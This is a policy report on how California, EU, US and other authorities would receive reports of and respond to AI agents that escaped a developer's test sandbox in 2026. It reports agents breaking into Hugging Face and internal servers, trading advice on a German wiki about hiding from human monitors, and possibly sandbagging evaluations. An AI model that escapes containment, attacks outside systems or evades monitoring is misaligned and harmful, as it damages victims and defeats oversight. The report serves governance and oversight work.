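Cal OES defended the narrow scope in September, after the METR report came out. A spokesperson told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

The legislature chose this threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This limit fits poorly with the law's own findings, which call for timely reports so that officials learn of emerging risks. An office that receives reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses will seldom learn anything that isn't already public.

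SB 53 gives Cal OES one other way to learn about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries describe a company's view of its risks and needn't mention a particular incident. The clause that lets Cal OES forward incident reports doesn't mention the summaries, while New York's law explicitly allows its office to share both.

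### Whether European law applied

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, an analyst at the think tank cep, argues that the EU's law also failed to cover the incident. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 55 imposes duties on providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model internally, so Küsters sees no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. The same problem will recur because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

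The Act's wording gives this argument more support than Küsters mentions. According to the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under that definition, Article 55 might not have applied to OpenAI's research model at all.

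The argument applies less easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that some of the agents ran on, because Article 2(8) covers testing before release, not every later test of a released model. If OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by July, it had Article 55 duties for that model while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version it had never offered to customers, without the usual safeguards. This answer looks weak because the safeguards it is known to have switched off included classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous activity, so the underlying model may have been the same.

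Other contrary readings are weaker. Article 55 of the EU AI Act does cover more than what happens after release, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". But that word appears in the duty to manage risk, not in the duty to report incidents, and both duties apply only if the provider has a regulated model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the code's safety chapter as applying throughout a model's lifecycle, not only at release, and act legal reads the reporting commitments the same way. By signing the code, OpenAI may therefore have committed to more than the Act requires. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and a company that hadn't signed it would have no such commitment.

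Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its test in a sandbox, so counting the agents' escape as real-world testing would stretch the term.

Even a provider covered by Article 55 has to report only serious incidents. The break-in caused no known death or disruption of critical infrastructure, and it isn't obvious that copying a few datasets and code repositories is "serious harm to property". The break-in fits much better as a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the code sets a five-day deadline. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, the deadline would have been 25 July.

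So OpenAI probably had no European reporting duty for the research model and an arguable one for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be odd for the duty to depend on the 5 per cent of agents that happened to run on the older model.

### The German wiki

OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about the hijacked German wiki. The European Commission would not say when OpenAI sent it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

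The date matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay. Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the story broke on 4 September. If OpenAI had a duty to report and filed only when the story came out, it might have missed even the code's longest deadline of 15 days, whereas a report filed in early August might have been on time. Outsiders don't know which happened or exactly when OpenAI found out.

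The legal basis is just as unclear. TNW points out that nobody stole anything and that no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applies. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents ran on released models. OpenAI may have filed because it believed it had to, because the code encouraged it, or as a precaution. According to act legal, filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a precautionary report carries little risk. The filing is therefore not proof that Article 55 covers such cases, or evidence that OpenAI thought the Hugging Face break-in was exempt.

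Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode either. Agents on the wiki exchanged advice about hiding from human monitors, which looks more like deceiving a developer than fooling an automatic scorer does. In that respect, the episode is closer to the law's fourth category than the break-in was. But it fails a different part of the category's test, because posting on an almost abandoned website is even weaker evidence of catastrophic risk.

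### Proposals to widen the duties

TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

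OpenAI's definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which had no security controls to get past because anyone could edit it. It would also leave out the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which were the earliest warning. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. If the law had required a report within 72 hours, a government office would have received it by 8 July, the day before the agents took over the Modal customer's application. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had expelled the agents. An early report might still have changed nothing, because an emergency office that received a few sentences about a software server would not have known that Hugging Face was in danger.

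Some critics doubt OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, says the costs of monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers and could become a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Kimura accepts that the protections may still be necessary. Exempting smaller companies would ease the burden, but their agents can break into servers too. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who was sceptical of OpenAI's record on the bill, welcomed its request for more regulation because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

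Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report any event that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks, without requiring proof of deception or loss of control. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would qualify even if they caused no harm. They argue that a company often can't establish deception without an investigation, and that the purpose of a report is to tell the government there is something to investigate.

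Under a broad test, an office with few technical staff could receive more minor reports than it can handle, and engineers would be writing them during an emergency. Companies might also look less carefully for problems if every discovery created paperwork. Arnold and Llerena answer that the law could require a simple notice first and a full report after the company has contained the incident, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. They also want minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking for problems. Their test is vague, and a company may honestly disagree with a regulator about what was unexpected, so they would let an agency refine the categories through regulations.

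California's agencies have little room to do that now. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law tells the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not to that of a critical safety incident. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. New York's office will be able to issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, though a rule can't easily override a statutory definition.

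State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July 2026 incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

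Küsters wants the European Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release. It could do so through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. The first two would be quicker, but neither can remove the exemption in Article 2(8). A duty that binds companies outside the code may require another amendment to the Act. Küsters compares the problem to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

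### When the company does not notice

All five duties depend on the company knowing that something has happened. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had removed them, and outside researchers brought the German wiki to public attention. Under any of these laws, the reporting period would not have started on the day of the harm.

Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence of the same weakness. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic then halted the tests and notified those organisations. It would not have found these cases any sooner under a duty to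 report unless it was also required to look for them. This is the best argument for the monitoring requirement in OpenAI's proposal.

Bad behaviour by AI systems is hard to detect at scale. Küsters distinguishes between recognising it in a single transcript and raising a useful alarm across millions of them. With that many transcripts, even a low false-alarm rate produces more alerts than people can read. According to Küsters, the first useful signs of trouble at OpenAI came from overloaded infrastructure, not from the agents' written reasoning.

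The EU's code takes a partial step by requiring signatories to watch outside sources. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, they must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. In California, anyone, including a victim or a researcher, can report a critical safety incident through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A victim would also have to explain why the incident met the legal definition, and for the first week Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it.

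Laws on cyberattacks and data breaches partly fill the gap, because they require the organisation that suffers the harm to report it. KQED contrasts the lack of mandatory public disclosure by AI developers with the California law that requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. European data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. A victim can comply without knowing whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

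But these laws cover only certain kinds of data or industries. An agent that steals source code or test answers may not trigger a law about personal information, and a wiki moderated by volunteers is unlikely to have a compliance department. The reports also go to different offices. A data-protection regulator learns what the intruder took and who was affected, but may never find out that an AI developer's test caused the breach.

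In the test scenario, the German bank would report to its financial supervisor if the payment failures passed the thresholds in the EU's rules for finance. The British hospitals would report to their data-protection regulator if the agent had compromised patients' records. The developer would have to tell Cal OES within 15 days if the loss of control had injured a patient. If Article 55 applied, the developer would have two days to tell the AI Office about the bank, but only if the disruption was "serious and irreversible". It might not be if payments resumed after a weekend. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would be a safer guide.

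None of the four AI laws names a British authority for the developer to notify. The cloud companies would not have to report under any of them, because they neither developed the agent nor provided the model. Even if the bank's supervisor, the hospitals' regulator, Cal OES and the AI Office each received an accurate, timely report of the same incident, none of the four laws would require them to compare the reports.

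## Which United States agency would lead the response?

No single American agency would lead the response to a major AI incident. Since 2016 the federal government has divided the response to serious cyber incidents among three agencies, each leading one part. A rogue AI agent that broke into computers would probably fall under the same arrangement. None of the three agencies can simply order a company to switch off an AI system.

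### How Washington divides a cyber incident

The arrangement comes from the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called Presidential Policy Directive 41 or PPD-41. According to MeriTalk, when the Obama administration announced the directive, homeland security adviser Lisa Monaco told a conference that it would help answer a question she often heard from companies after an attack: "who do I call for help?"

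PPD-41 splits the work into three parts, which go on at the same time.

| Part | What it involves | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Collecting evidence, working out who is responsible, linking related incidents, disrupting the attacker | Justice Department, through the FBI |
| Asset response | Helping victims protect and repair their systems, finding others at risk | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA |
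| Intelligence support | Building a shared picture of the threat and finding what is still unknown | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

Whichever federal agency first hears of an incident has to alert the others quickly.

The three leads take charge of their parts only in a "significant" cyber incident. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to American national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The agencies then form a temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior National Security Council committees can set one up, and so can any two of the agencies that regularly deal with such incidents. A group is mandatory if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. States, companies and foreign governments can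 join.

The group coordinates its member agencies, but each keeps control of its own staff and legal powers. If the members can't agree, they can take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials from across the government. This committee is the closest thing the United States has to a lead authority. It can settle a dispute between the FBI and CISA, but it has no authority over companies.

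There are good reasons for the split. PPD-41 gives the FBI its role because a foreign state might be behind a serious attack. A victim may also talk more openly to an agency that has come to repair its systems than to one building a criminal case. But the split doesn't settle the long-running dispute over whether to preserve a server as evidence or wipe it. The directive requires responders to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal, but doesn't rank the three.

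An attack by a rogue AI agent would count as a cyber incident even if nobody told the agent to attack, because the definition covers any event on or through a network that endangers computers or the data on them. Threat response is harder to apply, because the source of the attack may be a company that wants the agent stopped as much as the victim does and knows more about it than anyone else. The FBI would have to decide whether to treat that company as a partner or a suspect, and the company's lawyers would be considering the same question.

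In July, the FBI could have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect what each knew, since linking related incidents is one of its tasks under PPD-41. But both companies would have had to report first, and OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

### What remains of the 2016 plan

PPD-41 is a presidential instruction, not a law, so a later president can change or revoke it. Several of the offices it relied on have already changed. Congress created CISA in 2018, and the agency took over the centre that was to lead asset response. The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator the same year. The coordinator had chaired the Cyber Response Group, although the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) allows an equivalent successor to take the chair.

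The annex also called for a national cyber incident response plan within 180 days. Homeland Security published it in December 2016, and CISA circulated a draft update for comment in December 2024. Both documents came before AI agents had broken out of their developers' tests.

The Trump administration's main order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), doesn't replace the 2016 division of responsibilities. Signed on 2 June, it never mentions PPD-41 and leaves the agencies' existing legal authority intact. It deals mostly with finding software flaws and testing models before release, not with who takes charge when an AI system causes harm.

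The agencies still seem to work as they did before. CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI hacking tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. A day after that alert, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant partly to get reports of intrusions to the right responders faster (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). But people using AI carried out these attacks, so the responses provide little evidence of how the same agencies would handle an AI developer that had lost control of its own agents. The July 2026 incident doesn't show this either, because it may not have done enough harm to count as significant.

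CISA may also have too few people for the job. About 1,000 of its workers have left, and three senior House Democrats want a law requiring the agency to assess what it can still do (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Senators from both parties oppose Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

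### Sector risk management agencies

A sector risk management agency is the federal department responsible for helping one part of the country's critical infrastructure manage its risks. The Treasury does this for finance, the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the Department of Energy for power. The White House annex uses their older name, "sector-specific agencies", which Congress changed in 2021.

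During an incident, these departments help the rest of the government understand the practical consequences. The Treasury, for example, could explain which payments will fail next if a clearing system stays down. Each department joins the coordination group whenever an incident affects its sector or seems likely to affect it. The role itself doesn't authorize departments to give companies orders, though some have regulatory powers under other laws.

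AI is not its own critical infrastructure sector, although some people want the government to designate it as critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for the information technology sector, so its cybersecurity agency, CISA, is the natural contact for AI developers and cloud companies. On paper, CISA would both help the victims of a rogue AI agent and support the industry that built it.

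### The centre that tests AI models

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its name now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Like most AI safety institutes, it can't give developers orders.

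The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

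Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both outcomes are possible. But the account rests on two unnamed people, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

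In an emergency, a direct line to the White House could be valuable, because CAISI's experts can't act on their warnings themselves and the president's staff can at least call the people who can. An informal line is less dependable, because no one there is obliged to answer or to pass the warning to CISA and the FBI.

### The White House task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to his post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its job is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

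Four officials lead it, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026):

- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group includes the intelligence office but not the other two lead agencies in PPD-41, the FBI and CISA. It also excludes the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

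The day after the task force was announced, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out CISA's absence. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA already deals with those operators. In May, before the task force existed, former CISA director Jen Easterly had argued for empowering the agency to work with AI labs, cloud providers and foreign partners on the most serious software flaws, according to *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026).

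CISA's weakness is a better argument for rebuilding the agency than for replacing it with four senior officials, since none of the four runs an agency whose main job is to help a hospital or a power company recover from an attack. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to contribute to AI policy as it normally would. Some experts have also questioned how effective it is. A president who wants quick decisions might prefer the four officials because they report straight to him.

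CISA does have a part in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order created so that AI developers and infrastructure operators can share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them. The White House leads it with CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War, according to CDO Magazine. One aim is to stop companies from duplicating each other's efforts, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle might have helped with the flaw in Artifactory, but it isn't designed to stop agents that are already exploiting a flaw.

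The administration argues more broadly that cooperation works better than regulation, as the vice president did when the White House presented its accord with AI companies on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies may share more information with officials who can't punish them, and they can change a voluntary practice faster than Congress can amend a law. But the accord depends on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reports that his administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies are policing themselves.

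Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats in Congress want investigations of AI companies and new security rules, while Republicans object that federal officials aren't enforcing existing laws. More enforcement would help after an incident, but it wouldn't settle who takes charge during one.

### The October guidance on rogue agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most detailed federal advice on agents that escape their developers' control. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. CAISI, which is part of NIST, wrote the guidance with the other two agencies in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models escaped from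 tests and broke into real organisations' systems. The guidance is voluntary, and its ten practices follow the course of an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitoring tools and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity. |
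| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The guidance defines a "control incident" broadly, as significant actions by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take and that compromise either the operator's limits on its task or safeguards for human oversight. Nobody has to be hurt, whereas California's SB 53 usually requires a death, an injury or enormous damage. The July break-in easily fits the federal definition, and so does the agents' takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI discovered days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

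Some of the federal advice seems relevant to events at OpenAI over the summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recommendation to search test environments for hidden ways agents could leave notes for each other. The agencies also want companies to adopt shutdown policies and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they understand the risks. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests ten days later.

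The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which may be hard to avoid. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because people can't read so much data. The guidance also suggests using outside auditors. OpenAI used METR and Redwood Research after the July incident, but critics quoted by Johnson ask why AI companies don't turn to established incident-response firms.

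Under the guidance, companies should notify the affected parties, the government and the public when something goes wrong. The obvious federal contacts, already set out in PPD-41, are the FBI for an investigation and CISA for technical help. The Justice and Homeland Security departments are supposed to keep an up-to-date public list of whom to call. But the guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no rule. It also gives an agency that receives a notice no new power to intervene.

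### When the NSA asks a company to pause

The federal government can influence AI companies without giving them orders. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects things such as bank transfers and private messages.

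The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The NSA had some influence over AI developers. Under the June White House order, its director decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Companies have an interest in staying on good terms with an agency that sees their unreleased work. But the order gives the NSA no power to halt research, and its section on these models cannot be used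 to create a mandatory licence.

The request seems to have got the NSA some of what it wanted, or at least the companies moved in that direction. Whether the NSA should have got more is debatable. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and labs could make the same discoveries. A formal order would have needed a basis in law, and the companies could have challenged it in court. A request is quicker to make but easier to refuse. Companies can take days to weigh a request about research, but officials trying to stop an agent already inside a bank may have only minutes.

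### What a state can do

States can act without a federal AI law. They can enforce their own reporting laws, and their attorneys general can use consumer protection law. They can also prosecute computer crimes and ask a court to stop unlawful conduct by a company within their jurisdiction.

The president has tried to limit some of these powers. ExecutiveGov's *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* describes an order that directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband funding from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. General laws against hacking are much harder to challenge because they aren't AI laws.

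Governors also have emergency powers. Louisiana's governor declared an emergency in 2019 after cyberattacks on several school systems, which let the state send in its own experts. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes of a state of emergency, and the list isn't exhaustive, so a rogue agent might qualify. But the law requires extreme danger to people or property within the state. If a Californian company's agent did all its damage in Frankfurt and London, the governor probably couldn't declare an emergency.

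### The test scenario in Washington

In the test scenario, the developer and both cloud companies are American and some of the servers are in Virginia, but the bank and the hospitals are abroad. American bodies are responsible for at least part of four of the six functions, but none is responsible for ordering a stop or securing compensation.

| Function | Who would probably act | Does it have an owner? |
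|---|---|---|
| Receiving the warning | FBI or CISA | Partly. No federal AI law makes the developer call. |
| Declaring an emergency | National Security Council committees, or two agencies together | Yes, but only for the federal response |
| Ordering a stop | No body named in advance | No |
| Coordinating the response | A Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Partly. No agency directs the others. |
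| Investigating | FBI | Yes for crimes, no for the technical cause |
| Securing compensation | Courts, if the victims sue | No |

Suppose the developer calls the FBI as soon as it realises that it can't stop every copy. The FBI has to alert CISA, which can help the cloud companies search for the agent in Virginia. The agencies then have to decide whether the incident is significant. The effect on the American economy might be small, so the best argument for calling it significant would be harm to foreign relations, because an American company's software is disrupting German payments and British health care. The rule that requires a coordination group concerns infrastructure that Homeland Security has listed as vital to the United States, so it would probably not apply, and somebody would have to choose to form a group.

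The sector agencies could have only a small role in the response. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services know banks and hospitals, but they are responsible only for American ones, so they might not join until the agent reached a bank in New York. It's also unclear whether a dispute would go to the Cyber Response Group or to the new task force, since both coordinate federal policy from the White House.

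The hardest part of the response would be ordering the AI system shut down. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. CAISI and the NSA can advise. The Justice Department can ask a judge for a warrant or an injunction, but it would need a legal case against someone or something, and the developer may have committed no crime. The president might try an emergency law such as the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, and no court has decided whether it authorizes an order to shut down an AI system. Officials would most likely call the cloud companies and ask them to suspend the developer's accounts.

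The FBI could investigate afterwards, but it would be looking mainly for a crime. If nobody intended the attack, it might close the case without explaining why the agent behaved as it did. CAISI has people who could study that question, but they would need the developer's permission to examine the model.

PPD-41 does very little for the bank and the patients, because it leaves financial losses and liability to the affected organisation. The federal government is normally not involved in them when that organisation is private.

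## Who would lead in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China?

No single body in the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to have the job of leading the response to every serious AI incident. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers over AI developers, but it is a regulator and doesn't run emergency responses. The UK has an established rule for deciding which department takes charge, but that department might have no authority over the developer. China's national emergency plan mentions AI, but Chinese authorities have published few details of how they would respond to an AI incident.

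### Five kinds of authority in the EU

The EU divides the work by subject, and for most subjects its member states do the enforcing.

| Body | Subject | What it can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| National market surveillance authorities | AI products and high-risk AI systems | Order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system |
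| National cyber response teams | Attacks on computers and networks | Warn and help victims |
| Data protection authorities | Personal data | Ban a company from processing the data |
| Financial supervisors | Banks and other financial firms | Give orders to the firms they supervise |

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

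Market surveillance authorities keep unsafe products off the market. Under the Act, when they find that an AI system is dangerous and breaks the rules, they can give the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, they can temporarily ban the system in their own country. They will have less to enforce until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

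They may also lose some important cases to the EU's AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, examined the amendment to the Act in May, before its adoption. That version gave the AI Office sole supervision of any AI system whose provider had also built the underlying model, which would include an agent that OpenAI built on its own model.

Data protection authorities have more experience stopping an AI service. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The order worked because OpenAI obeyed it, but ChatGPT kept running in other countries. The same power would be of little use against an agent that attacks servers without processing personal data.

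Financial supervisors can tell a bank how to protect its customers, and they have some oversight of the cloud companies that banks depend on. They have no general authority over an AI developer whose agent attacks a bank from outside.

### What the AI Office can order

The European Commission formally takes the AI Office's decisions. Christoph describes three powers the Commission can use in sequence. It can first demand documents from a developer. If these leave questions open, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website.

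When the European Commission evaluates a model under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup might not reveal a model that was underperforming on purpose.

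These powers go well beyond what METR and Redwood Research had after the July 2026 incident, when they worked under terms agreed with OpenAI. The Commission would not need such an agreement if the AI Act covered the model.

Since August the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the main rules, refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information, TNW reports. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

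A fine can't stop an incident, though the threat of one might make a company more cooperative. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model might not stop an incident either. These terms come from product law and mean, roughly, that a company stops supplying a product or takes it back from customers. In July, most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model inside the company, so a ban on supplying that model in Europe would not have stopped the agents.

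The Commission could try to order a safety measure that amounted to a shutdown. But it would first have to show that the Act applied to a model that had never been on the market, and under the Act such orders normally follow an evaluation. Some released models also have more time to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to check which of their models qualify for the transition period, which covers models on the market before August 2025.

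### How quickly the AI Office can act

The fastest route is an interim measure, a temporary order that the Commission can issue before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural regulation, in force since 10 August, allows this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period, so an order within a day or two seems legally possible.

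But a developer can lose control of a model without breaking the Act, and then the Commission would have no grounds for an interim measure. The regulation also allows these measures only before formal proceedings begin. Uuk called this limit in the draft an "arbitrary constraint" because investigations of complex models can take a long time and the Commission may need to act quickly. Uuk also wanted explicit confirmation that interim measures apply to models already on the market. The final text includes neither change.

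A fine takes much longer. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Its record with large online platforms suggests that the process could take more than a year. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers in 2023, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

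The European Commission also prefers to talk to developers first. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if these aren't enough. That makes sense for a company with incomplete paperwork, but in an emergency officials would have to be willing to use their formal powers immediately.

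They would also need enough staff. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### The information requests of August 2026

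The Commission first used its new powers in August, after hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission didn't name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, so OpenAI may not have received a request.

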